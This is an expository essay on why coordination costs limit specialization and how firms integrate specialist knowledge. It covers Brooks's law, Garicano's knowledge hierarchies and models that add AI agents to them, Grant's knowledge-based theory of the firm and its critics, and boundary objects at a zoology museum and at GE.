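Becker and Murphy's formula makes coordination cost rise with team size but doesn't include a reason. One plausible reason is the time people spend talking to one another. If everyone in a team of *n* people has to keep in touch with everyone else, there are *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs. A team of 5 has 10 pairs, a team of 10 has 45 and a team of 50 has 1,225. Each person has *n*−1 colleagues to talk to, so the cost per person rises roughly in proportion to team size, as in the worked example in the previous section.

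Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made this count famous in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim now known as Brooks's law. The entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, explains that the gain from splitting the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the cost of communicating and merging the pieces grows with the square of that number.

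Suppose programmers work 40 hours a week and each spends two of them with every colleague. Five programmers then have 32 hours each for programming, or 160 in total. Ten have 22 hours each, or 220 in total, but fifteen have only 12 each, or 180 in total. Now suppose five programmers are four weeks from finishing when five more join, and the newcomers produce nothing for three weeks while they learn the project. During those weeks the original five each talk to nine colleagues and have only 110 hours a week in total for programming, so the project takes about 4.4 weeks instead of 4. If twelve weeks of work had been left, the same recruits would have saved nearly two weeks.

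Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. The law assumes that everyone has to talk to everyone else, which takes 45 links in a team of ten. If nine of them report to the tenth, the team needs only nine links. The coordination cost of a larger team therefore depends on who needs which information.

### Time spent absorbing messages

Bolton and Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994) assumes that it takes people time to absorb information sent by others. People get faster at this if they always handle the same kind of information, but then someone has to combine the different kinds.

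For example, a company sets prices for two products, and for each product someone has to read 20 sales reports and 20 cost reports a day. If two analysts take one product each and spend six minutes on each report, the reading takes 480 minutes in total. If one analyst reads all the sales reports and the other all the cost reports, practice might cut the time to four minutes a report, or 320 minutes in total. But neither can set a price alone, so one has to write a summary and the other has to read it. Specializing is worthwhile if writing and reading the summary takes less than 160 minutes. Splitting the reading among more analysts adds more summaries, and at some point the summaries take more time than the practice saves.

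The firm can also save time by limiting who talks to whom. An earlier version of the paper, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), treats the design of a firm largely as a choice of these limits. Bolton and Dewatripont find that the most efficient networks are centralized, and that people at the top hand work down only when they are overloaded.

Such a network requires the firm to know in advance which pieces of information belong together. In Swanson's case, nobody had a reason to send summaries of fish-oil research to doctors who treated Raynaud's, so even a very efficient network might not have included that link.

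### Passing hard problems up

Another cost arises when workers get stuck and have to ask for help. Luis Garicano modeled this in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) sets out a simple version of his model. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a more knowledgeable person, the solver. The solver spends time on every question, including those she can't answer, because neither side knows beforehand whether she can. In return, only a few people need to learn the solutions to rare problems. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

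The number of workers that one solver can help, known as the span of control, is 1/(*h* × (1−*z*)). Here *z* is the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and *h* is the time the solver spends on a question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. If workers solve 80 percent of their problems and *h* is a tenth, one solver can help 50 workers.

In Garicano's model, people also choose what to learn. Suppose a boiler repair company has promised to fix every fault. Of every 100 faults, 60 are common, 30 are uncommon and 10 are rare. A repair takes a technician an hour, with or without advice. Everyone knows the common faults. Keeping up with the uncommon faults takes 20 of every 100 working hours, and keeping up with the rare ones takes 40.

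If answering a question takes an expert an hour, the company does best with two layers, technicians and experts. The technicians study the uncommon faults, which leaves each of them 80 hours for repairs, and each asks an expert about 8 rare faults. An expert who studies only rare faults has 60 hours for questions and can support 7.5 technicians. The company completes about 71 repairs per person, compared with 40 if everyone learned everything.

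Now suppose video calls cut the time for a question to 24 minutes. Technicians then do better to stop studying and ask about all 40 of the harder faults. An expert in uncommon faults can support five technicians, and one expert in rare faults can support three such groups. These 19 people complete 1,500 repairs, or about 79 each. If better manuals then halve the time everyone needs to study, it is again better for technicians to learn the uncommon faults, and the middle layer of experts disappears.

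| | Time per question | Best number of layers | Technicians per expert they ask | Repairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 minutes | 2 | 7.5 | 71 |
| After cheaper communication | 24 minutes | 3 | 5 | 79 |
| After cheaper learning as well | 24 minutes | 2 | 22 | 86 |

In this example, cheaper communication adds a layer and reduces the span, while cheaper learning does the opposite. The effect of communication on the span is less certain than the other effects, because shorter calls also let each expert take more questions. If the technicians had kept studying, an expert could have supported nearly 19 of them after the change. In Ide and Talamàs's model, people cannot change what they know, and cheaper communication always lets the best solvers help larger teams.

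Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, find a similar contrast when people differ in skill. Easier learning and easier communication have opposite effects on wage inequality and the organization of firms. The effect of better information technology therefore depends on whether it makes learning easier, as a searchable manual does, or asking for help easier, as a video call does. In a later survey, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, they report that the first empirical studies confirmed many of the theory's main predictions, though they helped to develop the theory themselves.

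In Garicano's model, the problems are independent. One technician's repair doesn't change what another has to do, so the only coordination cost is the time experts spend helping. But often the pieces of work have to fit together, as the parts of a camera or the chapters of a book do.

### Responding to local news

In *Adaptive Organizations*, Dessein and Santos (2006) quote an account of camera design at Kodak, where several groups designed parts at the same time from one basic plan. The groups made changes along the way, often improvements, without telling one another, and the parts didn't fit together at the end.

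In their model, each worker learns something about his own task that nobody else can see, and would like to respond to it. Whenever he does, the people in charge of the other tasks have to adjust, but his message gets through to them only with probability *p*. The firm has *n* tasks and gives *t* of them to each worker. The best policy is for a worker to respond to this fraction of the news:

*a* / (*a* + *c* × (*n*−*t*) × (1−*p*))

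Here *a* measures how much it matters to respond to local news and *c* how much it matters that the tasks fit together. A worker can respond fully if he does all the tasks himself, since he always knows what he has changed, or if his messages always get through. Otherwise he should respond only partly, and less as *c* or the number of tasks others do rises.

A firm can therefore avoid coordination problems either by giving each worker many related tasks and letting him respond to what he finds, or by having everyone stick to a plan. If everyone follows the plan, the parts fit together however narrow the jobs are. On an assembly line, for example, jobs are extremely specialized and depend heavily on one another, and workers follow a strict script.

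This is why specialization can fall and then rise as tasks become more dependent on one another. The table shows one of Dessein and Santos's examples, a firm with twelve tasks in which no messages get through and responding to news matters relatively little.

| How much the tasks must fit together (*c*) | Best number of tasks per worker | Share of local news workers respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
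| 0.01 | 3 | 72% |
| 0.03 | 6 | 56% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 17% |

Tasks that don't depend on one another need no coordination, so everyone can specialize. With some dependence, the firm gives each worker several tasks so that workers can respond to news without causing many mismatches. With still more dependence, it gives up most of that responsiveness and specializes again. In Becker and Murphy's model, a higher coordination cost always means less specialization, so only the first part of this pattern appears. If responding to news matters enough, the firm keeps broadening jobs as dependence grows, as Becker and Murphy would expect.

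Better communication can also reduce specialization. In another of their examples with twelve tasks, each worker should do one task if no messages get through, four if half of them do, and one again if 95 percent do. When communication is very poor, the firm sticks to a plan. Once messages get through fairly often, the firm benefits from letting people respond to news, and broader jobs reduce the mismatches that remain. Narrow jobs and flexible workers go together only when communication is nearly perfect.

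Dessein and Santos wanted to explain why many firms were giving employees broader jobs and more teamwork, a trend that other researchers had documented in the 1990s. Computers were making communication easier and trade was enlarging markets, conditions in which Smith's account and Becker and Murphy's would both suggest narrower jobs. *The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos 2003), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the main limit on specialization is how much freedom employees have to adapt their work, not how important coordination is.

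Direct evidence for the theory is thin. Dessein and Santos cite a 1986 comparison of Japanese and American firms in which jobs were more specialized where tasks depended more on one another, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. The theory is also difficult to refute, because better communication may lead to either more or less specialization. Testing it would require measuring separately how much workers have to respond to news.

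Research seems to need a lot of this freedom, because an experiment is hardly worth running if everyone can plan for its outcome. If so, the model suggests that researchers who share a problem should have fairly broad jobs unless they can keep one another informed very reliably.

### Models that include AI

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to Garicano's hierarchy. All the agents have the same knowledge, and firms can run a great many of them, so human time is the scarce resource. An agent can work on problems or help people who are stuck. AI does not reduce communication time in this model, because a human solver spends as long answering an agent as answering a person. In one illustration, answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem, and an agent solves 42.5 percent of problems by itself. An expert can then support about 3.5 agents, or about 13 if the agents solve 85 percent.

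AI agents that know about as much as ordinary workers move some people from routine work into solving harder problems, while agents that know about as much as the human solvers move some of those solvers into routine work. The best solvers can end up with smaller teams if they used to help workers who knew more than the AI does, because the AI workers need help more often and each solver can support fewer of them.

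In the model, no firm uses AI agents both as workers and as the solvers who help them, because an agent gains nothing by asking a copy that gets stuck on the same problems. This result assumes that the agents are the same in every relevant way, which isn't true when copies have read different documents.

Mert Demirer and four co-authors consider a different saving, which comes from having AI do several steps in a row. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a person who uses AI for a single step has to check the result. If AI does a run of steps, the person checks only the final result and has the AI start again if it is wrong.

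Their example has three steps, which might take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes. AI does the middle step correctly only 30 percent of the time, so a person is better at it. If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time. But if AI does all three, each attempt succeeds about 26 percent of the time and takes a person four minutes to check, so the work takes about four attempts, or 15.6 minutes, on average. AI should therefore do the middle step despite being worse at it, because stopping for a person to do it would take more human time.

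The calculation assumes that the final check catches every error and takes no longer for three steps than for one. These assumptions may be reasonable for a report with a known purpose, but they are often doubtful in research, where a mistake in preparing the data can produce a plausible result.

Over a longer period, firms can also change who does which tasks. The economists assume that a worker's pay reflects every skill the job requires, even when most of those skills are not in use, as when a professor wipes the board. Splitting a job avoids paying for unused skills but adds a hand-off.

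In a second example with three tasks, the firm would make each a separate job if hand-offs cost nothing. With hand-offs, combining the first two tasks lowers the total cost from 18.5 to 18, mainly because the first worker is expensive and would otherwise spend three hours handing over. Suppose AI takes over the first task and a worker only checks the result, which takes as long as the original task but needs a third of the skill. Separate jobs then cost 10.5 and the combination costs 11, so AI makes the jobs narrower here. In other cases it makes them broader, because checking AI's work needs less skill, so the firm pays for less idle skill. The economists make no general prediction about which effect is larger.

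They do find evidence that AI tends to do consecutive steps. They compared the steps AI could do with those it was doing, using business processes that practitioners had listed in order and occupational task lists that a language model had ordered. AI did neighboring steps far more often than chance would explain, and people used it for a smaller share of the work where the steps it could do were scattered. These results describe jobs as they are now, because firms have not yet had enough time to redesign them around AI.

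## The view that firms exist to integrate specialist knowledge

Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy whatever they need from one another. Many later economists explained firms as a response to dishonesty. Oliver Williamson, the best known of them, based his account on opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". A supplier may lie, or demand more money halfway through a job, and no contract can cover every case, so a company is sometimes better off making a part itself.

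The business strategy scholar Robert Grant (1996), in *Toward a knowledge-based theory of the firm*, describes a firm as an institution for integrating its members' specialist knowledge. On his account, only individuals know things, and each can learn a limited amount, so they specialize. But almost everything they make requires several kinds of knowledge. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning its holder cannot fully put it into words, so others cannot simply read or buy it. A firm's main job is therefore to apply what its members know, rather than to create new knowledge.

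Suppose a company wants to make a small hearing aid. It needs an acoustics engineer, a battery chemist, a designer for the plastic shell, and an audiologist, who tests people's hearing and fits the aids. The product requires all four kinds of knowledge, but teaching all four to everyone would lose the gains from specializing.

### Four ways to use knowledge without teaching it

Grant describes four mechanisms: rules and directives, sequencing, routines, and group problem solving.

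People can follow a rule without knowing most of the reasons for it. The chemist knows why a small battery swells as it ages, but the shell designer only needs the chemist's written rule that every shell must leave half a millimeter of space around the battery. The economist Harold Demsetz, on whom Grant draws, had made this argument in 1988. Love's *On the Opportunism-Independent Theory of the Firm* quotes his short version, "Direction substitutes for education". Demsetz added that people can also use knowledge by buying a product, because using a thing usually takes less knowledge than making it. For example, a person can wear a hearing aid without knowing acoustics.

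Rules save time when the same situation keeps coming up. Suppose the chemist needs 30 hours to work out the battery rule, and the designer then needs one hour to apply it to each new model. Without the rule, all four would meet for three hours per model, which is 12 hours of work. The rule saves time overall from the third model on. If the company switches to a new kind of battery after every second model, the rule never saves time. Rules also work badly for tacit knowledge. An audiologist may see from a patient's face that a hearing aid is uncomfortable but be unable to write instructions for noticing it.

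With sequencing, each specialist works in turn on what the previous one has finished. The designer draws the shell, a toolmaker cuts the mold, and assembly follows. The Birmingham gun-makers worked in much this way and needed to say little to one another. Sequencing gets expensive when a late step forces a change to an early one. If the first wearers complain after the toolmaker has cut the mold, the company has to pay for another. It can lower that risk by letting the steps overlap, but then the specialists have to talk to one another again.

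A routine is a pattern of joint action that a group has practiced until a small signal is enough to start it. Suppose a team of four has to put every prototype of a hearing aid through the same tests. The first time, this might take them a whole day. By the twentieth prototype they might finish in an hour and hardly speak, because each knows what the others will do next. Routines can make use of tacit knowledge that nobody could turn into a rule. But a group has to build them up through repetition and may lose them when a member leaves. A company that makes one model and then closes never saves enough time to make up for the practice.

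Some problems require the group to work out a solution together. Suppose the finished aid whistles because the microphone is so close to the loudspeaker that it picks up the amplified sound. The acoustics engineer wants to seal the ear more tightly, but the audiologist knows that a tight seal makes wearers' own voices boom, so some will stop wearing the aid. Moving the microphone would take space from the battery. None of the four knows enough to settle this alone, and nobody could have written a rule for it beforehand. A week of joint work takes 160 hours, much of it spent explaining. Grant would therefore keep group problem solving for tasks that are unusual, complex and important, and use less time-consuming mechanisms for everything else.

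### What specialists have to share

All four mechanisms depend on common knowledge, Grant's term for what the members of a group share. The battery rule, for example, is useless to a designer who cannot read a technical drawing. Common knowledge includes a language, symbols such as drawings and statistics, some overlap between specialties, and an idea of who knows what. Partial overlap is best, because people who know exactly the same things gain nothing by combining their knowledge, while people who share nothing can manage only the simplest cooperation. Even a shared vocabulary may not be enough, since an engineer and an audiologist can mean different things by a "comfortable" hearing aid. Writers on translation between professions study this kind of difficulty.

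In a companion paper, *Prospering in Dynamically-Competitive Environments*, Grant proposes three measures of how well a firm integrates knowledge. Efficiency is how little of its specialists' time and skill the firm uses to combine what they know. It improves with common knowledge and repetition. Scope is how many kinds of knowledge the firm combines. A wide scope makes a product harder for competitors to copy but usually leaves the firm's members with less knowledge in common. Flexibility is how easily the firm can bring in new knowledge or recombine what it has.

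These goals conflict. The hearing-aid company might become very efficient by relying on its testing routine. If aids then have to connect to telephones, it needs a radio engineer, who knows none of the routine and whose antenna changes what the others have to test. Grant concludes that firms will find it hard to respond as quickly as management writers were recommending for unstable markets. He thinks networks of firms can help in such cases. A company that does not know how long it will need radio expertise can work with a radio firm instead of hiring.

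The theory plausibly explains why a firm would use meetings for some work and manuals for the rest. It is harder to test, because Grant developed it by argument, without measuring efficiency, scope or flexibility in actual firms.

### Firms as communities

Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, had already argued that firms are better than markets at sharing and transferring the knowledge of individuals and groups. They divide this knowledge into information, such as who knows what, and know-how, such as how to organize a team. Unlike Grant, they place some of it in the firm itself, which they call a social community with "organizing principles that are not reducible to individuals". On this view, if all four hearing-aid specialists left within a few years and were replaced one at a time, the company might still be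 good at making hearing aids.

In *What Firms Do?* (1996), Kogut and Zander asked why such a community should end at the boundary of the firm, when knowledge might also reside in a network of firms that work together. They answered largely in terms of identity, arguing that people who think of themselves as members of the same firm find it easier to coordinate and to learn from one another.

### Could a contract do the same?

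The economist Nicolai Foss replied in *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm* (1996) that such theories cannot explain why firms exist unless they bring back something like opportunism. Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, write that if everyone were honest, people could meet "under the same factory roof", rent equipment to one another and integrate their knowledge as a team without forming a firm. The acoustics engineer, the chemist, the designer and the audiologist could each stay self-employed and sign a contract to follow common rules, work in a set order and meet when a problem arose.

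This is a serious objection to Grant because none of his four mechanisms requires a common employer. On a building site, for example, independent electricians and plumbers follow the architect's drawings in sequence. Foss and Klein make the same point against Kogut and Zander, noting that industrial districts, where many small firms in one trade work close together, also develop shared knowledge. In *More Critical Comments on Knowledge-Based Theories of the Firm*, Foss also objected to the appeal to identity because it explains firms by people's preference for firms, which is not an economic explanation.

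One reply is that honest people still disagree. Conner and Prahalad (1996), in *A resource-based theory of the firm*, argue that people apply different knowledge to their work depending on whether they are employees or independent contractors. Suppose the engineer is sure that moving the microphone will cure the whistle and the designer doubts it. As an independent contractor, the designer acts on her own judgment until the engineer persuades her, and he may be unable to explain a hunch that comes from twenty years of practice. As an employee, she can follow the decision of a manager who trusts the engineer even if she still doubts him, so the firm uses his knowledge instead of hers.

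Foss answered that this describes an employment contract and leaves out the ownership of buildings and machines, which he regarded as essential to a firm. A simpler objection is that the designer could stay independent and sign a contract to follow the engineer's decisions on microphones. Demsetz himself acknowledged that people can obtain direction by contract where that is efficient.

Love replies on Coase's behalf that a firm reduces the number of contracts. If every pair of specialists needed a contract, the number would grow quickly, like the links in Brooks's count, and someone would have to find the right people and settle the terms even if nobody cheated. A firm that hires all the specialists needs only one contract with each. But so does a general contractor who hires independent specialists, so the argument explains the need for a central party better than it explains why that party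 is an employer.

Love also denies that contracts serve only to prevent cheating. He cites a study of the British offshore oil and gas industry, a community so close that deceit is difficult. Its contracts encouraged engineers to find new technical solutions and helped staff carry expertise from the oil companies to their contractors. This supports Love's claim about contracts, but it also supports Foss, because separate companies integrated specialist knowledge by contract. Love takes another example, the crew of a racing yacht, from the economist Birger Wernerfelt. The crew all want to win, but they obey the skipper because following orders is the quickest way to coordinate. Authority can evidently reduce the need for communication even when interests don't conflict, but a yacht crew need not be a firm either.

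Demsetz avoided part of the problem by counting anyone who produces for others as a firm, including a self-employed person. He also pointed out that people can always divide a task further, so even perfectly honest producers would each carry out many steps that others could have done. Dishonesty therefore cannot explain why producers do most of these steps themselves. His argument explains why one person does many steps, but not why several people should share one employer.

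### Matching the organization to the problem

Nickerson and Zenger (2004), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of the Firm*, start from a problem and ask which kind of organization would solve it best. The answer depends on how strongly the choices involved affect one another. For a company that makes hearing aids, designing the charger is nearly a separate problem. Outside suppliers can improve the charger one feature at a time and keep the profit from their improvements, so the company should buy it on the market.

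When choices interact, a change that helps alone may hurt in combination, so specialists who change one feature at a time can get stuck. They first have to pool what they know to judge which combinations are worth trying. Self-interest makes this harder, because a specialist who reveals a good idea may lose it to someone else, and one who wants to become indispensable may steer the work toward his own field. Nickerson and Zenger argue that a firm weakens both temptations, because its members' pay depends less directly on who contributed which idea.

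For problems with a moderate amount of interaction, they recommend that a manager decide, for example, how to divide the space in the shell between the battery and the electronics. If the whistle involves too many interactions for any manager to understand, they recommend consensus among the specialists, which is slow and expensive because people have to develop a common language first. Their theory is clearer than Grant's about where a market would fail, but it achieves this by bringing back self-interest, which Foss had said was necessary.

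Foss accepted much of the approach as an explanation of firms' boundaries. He and Klein think that differences in what firms can do probably help determine which activities each firm takes on. They add that explaining things to outsiders can be costly even when nobody has a reason to mislead. Foss and Foss conclude that much of the knowledge-based approach can be restated in the terms of ordinary organizational economics, and that the rest concerns learning, limited rationality and differences in how people think. Both sides agree that knowledge affects firms' boundaries, but they still disagree about why firms exist.

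### Where a research group should draw its borders

For a research group, where the firm's boundary lies matters more than why firms exist. Demsetz's and Grant's reasoning suggests that a group can buy a result from outside if it can use the result without knowing how it was produced, and should otherwise do the work itself. A group running a trial of fish oil can buy the capsules from a supplier, because the doctors can learn what they need from a certificate of the contents. But the statistician belongs in the group from the beginning, even if she is needed for only a few hours a week. Deciding how many patients to recruit and what to count as an attack requires knowledge of both statistics and the disease, and a mistake in either decision is hard to repair once the trial is over.

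Members of the group need not share an employer. Scientists at different universities often design a study together without any firm, as one would expect from Foss's objection. *The Underdetermined Knowledge-Based Theory of the MNC*, a critique of Kogut and Zander's work on multinational companies, describes firms as only one of many kinds of community whose shared norms and language make it easy to exchange knowledge. An academic discipline seems to be another. A group that recruits only within one discipline therefore gets its common knowledge easily but has fewer kinds of knowledge to combine.

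Outsourcing too much is also risky. *Capabilities and the Theory of the Firm* (Foss, 1996) recounts the complaint that Western companies had cut costs by handing production to Asian suppliers, then lost track of the technology and found that some suppliers had become competitors. A research group that outsources all its data analysis could similarly lose the ability to judge the quality of the analysis.

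Under Nickerson and Zenger's approach, a group would change its boundaries for each new problem. Under Grant's account, it would have reason to do so less often, because members build common knowledge and routines slowly and lose much of them when the group breaks up. Under both views, the group has to know what kind of problem it has before it can choose its members.

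## The view that knowledge must be translated between professions

Grant thought that specialists could cooperate if they had enough common knowledge, such as a shared language and some overlap between their fields. Other researchers have looked more closely at what happens when they have too little of it. Two professions may understand the same word, drawing or specimen differently, and neither may notice until something goes wrong. On this view, part of the cost of coordination is translation, which means finding out what a shared word or object means to another group and resolving enough of the difference to keep working together.

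### A museum with many purposes

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer describe the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908, paid for its building, salaries and expeditions, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. The zoologist Joseph Grinnell was its first director.

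Grinnell wanted to explain how changes in the environment drive natural selection. He needed to know which species lived together at a given place, season and time of day, and he needed comparable records from decades later. Alexander cared little about the theory. She wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, which she saw disappearing as people settled the land. Amateur collectors enjoyed the camping and the hunt, hoped to contribute to science and wanted support for conservation. Trappers wanted money, or an animal they could eat in exchange for one of interest to the museum. The university wanted prestige, and was content to have a museum as long as Alexander paid for it.

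These aims could conflict over a single animal. In 1911 Alexander complained to Grinnell that two skulls had arrived broken, because it seemed next to impossible to persuade a trapper not to hit an animal on the head. The damage did not lower the price of the skin, but it was a loss to a biologist who wanted to measure the skull.

Grinnell dealt with such problems largely by standardizing methods. In a handout, he told his students to number everything from an expedition in one series, to record the county and altitude of each capture, and to "attend minutely to proper punctuation". He also told them to write full notes even when the information seemed to have little value, since nobody could foresee what later researchers would need. Collectors could follow these rules without learning any ecology or accepting Grinnell's views on evolution. The rules also left them free to camp, hunt and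 add to their own collections. Star and Griesemer consider this freedom essential, since volunteers would not have accepted much more discipline.

Grinnell and his colleagues then turned the collectors' notes into ecology. They plotted the species found at each place on a map, then overlaid maps of temperature, rainfall and similar conditions. The condition whose limits best matched those of a species was the most likely to be what kept it from spreading further. If a mouse lives on both hot and cool hillsides, but never where less than a certain amount of rain falls, rain is a better explanation than heat. The person who trapped the mouse did not need to know that anyone would study what limited its range.

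### Sharing things without agreeing on them

Star and Griesemer call the specimens, forms and maps boundary objects, which are things that groups with different knowledge can all use without fully agreeing on what they mean. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own needs, but it stays stable enough for all of them to recognize it as the same thing. A trapper saw a bobcat as something to sell, an amateur saw it as a piece of vanishing California, and Grinnell saw it as evidence that the species had lived at a certain place on a certain date.

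They found four types at the museum and did not regard the list as complete.

| Type | Example at the museum | How it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Repository (an indexed collection) | The stored specimens | People could take what they needed without discussing their purposes |
| Ideal type (a simplified description that fits no single case exactly) | The concept of a species | People could adapt a rather vague idea to what they had in front of them |
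| Coincident boundaries (one outline with different contents) | The map of California | Amateurs filled it with trails and campsites, biologists with ecological zones |
| Standardized form | The form that collectors filled out for each animal | Information from distant places arrived in the same shape |

California was a good boundary because it suited nearly everyone. The amateurs cared about their own state, the university had a duty to serve its people, and Grinnell got a varied region small enough to study in detail. A member of the museum's staff later joked that anyone who reached the Nevada border should turn around and drive the other way.

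A weakness of repositories for research is that people can use one without discussing their purposes, so they may never learn that they could help one another. The medical library that Swanson searched served both fish-oil researchers and Raynaud's specialists, but it did not bring them together.

Shared forms may also change how coordination cost grows as more groups join. If every pair of groups needed a separate understanding, the number of understandings would grow like the links in Brooks's count. With one common form, each new group has to learn only that form. But people first have to find a form that every group will accept. Star and Griesemer describe this as substantial work for everyone involved but do not measure it.

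Money also held the museum together. The trappers took part for payment, and Star and Griesemer group the university with them, as a participant that dealt in money but did not share the goal of preservation. Alexander hired and fired the staff and approved expenses in minute detail. Grinnell had more faith in a salaried field man, who would turn in everything he found, than in buying specimens here and there. So the museum offers some support for the view that firms integrate knowledge through employment. But nobody could give the amateurs orders, and boundary objects better explain why they sent in specimens that biologists could use.

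### From transferring knowledge to changing it

Paul Carlile, a management scholar who studied product development in the car industry, was interested in cases where people have to change their minds, which the museum's collectors rarely had to do. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile 2004) distinguishes three kinds of boundary between specialists.

At a syntactic boundary, the groups already share a language that covers whatever each needs to know from the other, such as a price or a technical specification, so they only have to transfer information. At a semantic boundary, something new has made familiar terms ambiguous, and the groups have to translate by learning what the other now means. At a pragmatic boundary, the groups also have conflicting interests, because a change that suits one would make the other's hard-won knowledge less useful. They then have to transform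 what they know, not just explain it. Crossing a pragmatic boundary also requires a common language and common meaning.

In a second paper, *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004), Carlile applies this to engines for passenger jets. Pratt & Whitney dominated the market through the 1980s. In the early 1990s, General Electric began selling engines at cost and earning its profit from servicing them. This was risky because one engine could cost over $10 million and a new model about $750 million to develop. But airlines were flying planes for 25 or 30 years instead of the expected 15, so each engine would need decades of maintenance. For the plan to work, GE's designers had to make engines easy to service, which required the mechanics' knowledge.

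Some of this knowledge only needed to reach the right people. Suppose the mechanics report that a certain seal fails every two years and takes nine hours to replace. Both groups understand this, so a shared database would be enough to pass it on.

Other terms had changed meaning. Carlile asks what "price" or "the right specification" means once a company earns its money from service. Suppose the designers take "easy to service" to mean that parts seldom fail, while the mechanics take it to mean that they can reach the parts quickly. The designers put a sturdy cover over the seal. The seal now fails every two and a half years, but the job takes twelve hours, so the yearly work rises from 4.5 hours to 4.8. The designers believe they have done what the mechanics asked. Sending them the same reports twice as fast will not correct this, because they will keep reading "easy to service" in their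 own way until somebody notices the difference and explains it.

Even if the designers do understand, the best solution may be to move the seal to the outside of the engine, which makes the engine slightly less efficient. Engineers who have built their careers on efficiency would be giving up some of what they are good at. A clearer explanation might even make them resist harder, because they would see exactly what they would lose. GE put maintenance staff in contact with the design engineers, and the maintenance staff sometimes strongly suggested design changes. Carlile emphasizes that this required GE to change who belonged to the product team and who had the power to question other people's views.

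Sending more or faster messages therefore solves only the syntactic problem. In Dessein and Santos's model, workers can respond freely to local news once every message gets through. Carlile considers messages that arrive intact but still do not lead to cooperation. Extra contact can help at a semantic boundary, but only if people use it to ask one another what they mean.

GE rose from a distant third place to first in about a decade. Pratt & Whitney also saw that service mattered and bought service companies, but they made money only when they serviced GE's engines, and in most cases lost money servicing Pratt & Whitney's. Carlile attributes this to treating a pragmatic boundary as a syntactic one. Pratt & Whitney had acquired the mechanics' knowledge without changing its products or its organization. If he is right, the case also bears on the dispute between Grant and Foss, because putting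 designers and mechanics under one owner was not enough to integrate their knowledge.

Other explanations could also fit the evidence. Selling engines at cost would have attracted airlines even if GE had not changed any designs. Engines stay in use for decades, so many of those that Pratt & Whitney was repairing had probably been designed before anyone asked for easy servicing. It would help to know how many hours of maintenance each company's engines needed before and after the change.

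An economist might also describe a pragmatic boundary as ordinary bargaining, one of the coordination costs on Becker and Murphy's list, and conclude that the company should compensate the designers for what they lose. Compensation settles who bears the loss, but the designers still need time to learn a different way of designing, however much the company pays them. Carlile criticizes Grant and other knowledge-based theorists for giving too little attention to power and to how past learning shapes what people are willing to do next.

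Carlile writes that a firm's capability at a boundary is the capacity of its common knowledge multiplied by people's ability to use it. A detailed computer model of an engine does not help a team whose mechanics cannot operate it. He does not quantify either factor, so the formula mainly expresses that neither can make up for the absence of the other.

*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) models how hospitals adopted CT scanners, building on an earlier study by Stephen Barley. In the model, doctors and technologists gain knowledge by scanning patients, and that knowledge in turn affects how they work. The benefits of the scanner are likely to come fastest when the two occupations have balanced expertise in operating it. Although this result comes from a formal model, it suggests that training only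 the more senior profession could delay those benefits.

### Settling a misunderstanding with the part in hand

In *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, Bechky (2003) studied engineers, technicians and assemblers on a production floor. She traced their misunderstandings to differences in their language, work settings and ideas of the product. Engineers knew the product mainly through drawings, and assemblers through building it. The groups often settled a misunderstanding by handling the physical part.

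Suppose a drawing calls for a bracket to sit flat against a frame. The assembler reports that it doesn't fit, but the engineer checks the dimensions and replies that it does. Repeating those messages wouldn't settle the disagreement. When the assembler holds the bracket against the frame, the engineer sees a ridge of weld that the drawing leaves out. The assembler may also learn, for example, why the engineer needs the bracket to be flat and cannot simply add a washer.

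Bechky argues that such moments transform how people understand the product, as well as passing on facts. The museum's forms allowed collectors and biologists to cooperate without understanding one another, whereas the part helped engineers and assemblers understand each other well enough to solve a new problem. A form takes less effort when the same exchange happens thousands of times, but it is not much use when the problem is something nobody thought to include on it.

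Handling the part requires people to be in the same place and to have a physical object. Researchers often disagree about things they cannot pick up. A doctor and a statistician planning a trial for Raynaud's patients cannot handle an "attack", but they could go through thirty patients' diaries together and compare which episodes each would count as one.

Teams may also need several objects at once. Zasa and Buganza (2024), in *Artefacts as boundary objects for concept development*, compared combinations of objects that teams use to develop a concept. Combinations for envisioning a product helped people cross semantic boundaries, and combinations for designing it helped them cross pragmatic ones. Star and Griesemer likewise thought they were dealing with systems of boundary objects, and separated the four types only for analysis.

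### When everything becomes a boundary object

Writers on organizations have since applied the term "boundary object" to almost anything that two groups share. Star (2010) objected to this in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept* ("This is not a boundary object! Reflections on the origin of a concept"). She wrote that most users of the concept had concentrated on interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups understand the same thing differently. Groups also differ in how they understand a flag, a river or the word "quality", so interpretive flexibility alone does little to distinguish boundary objects from other things.

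Star pointed out that the original article had two further components. One is how the groups' work, and the information they need for it, are organized. The other is the movement back and forth between a loosely structured common version of the object and the more precise versions that groups make for their own use. At the museum, everyone shared the outline of California, but the biologists and the amateurs drew separate detailed maps inside it. Star added that the concept is not useful at every scale.

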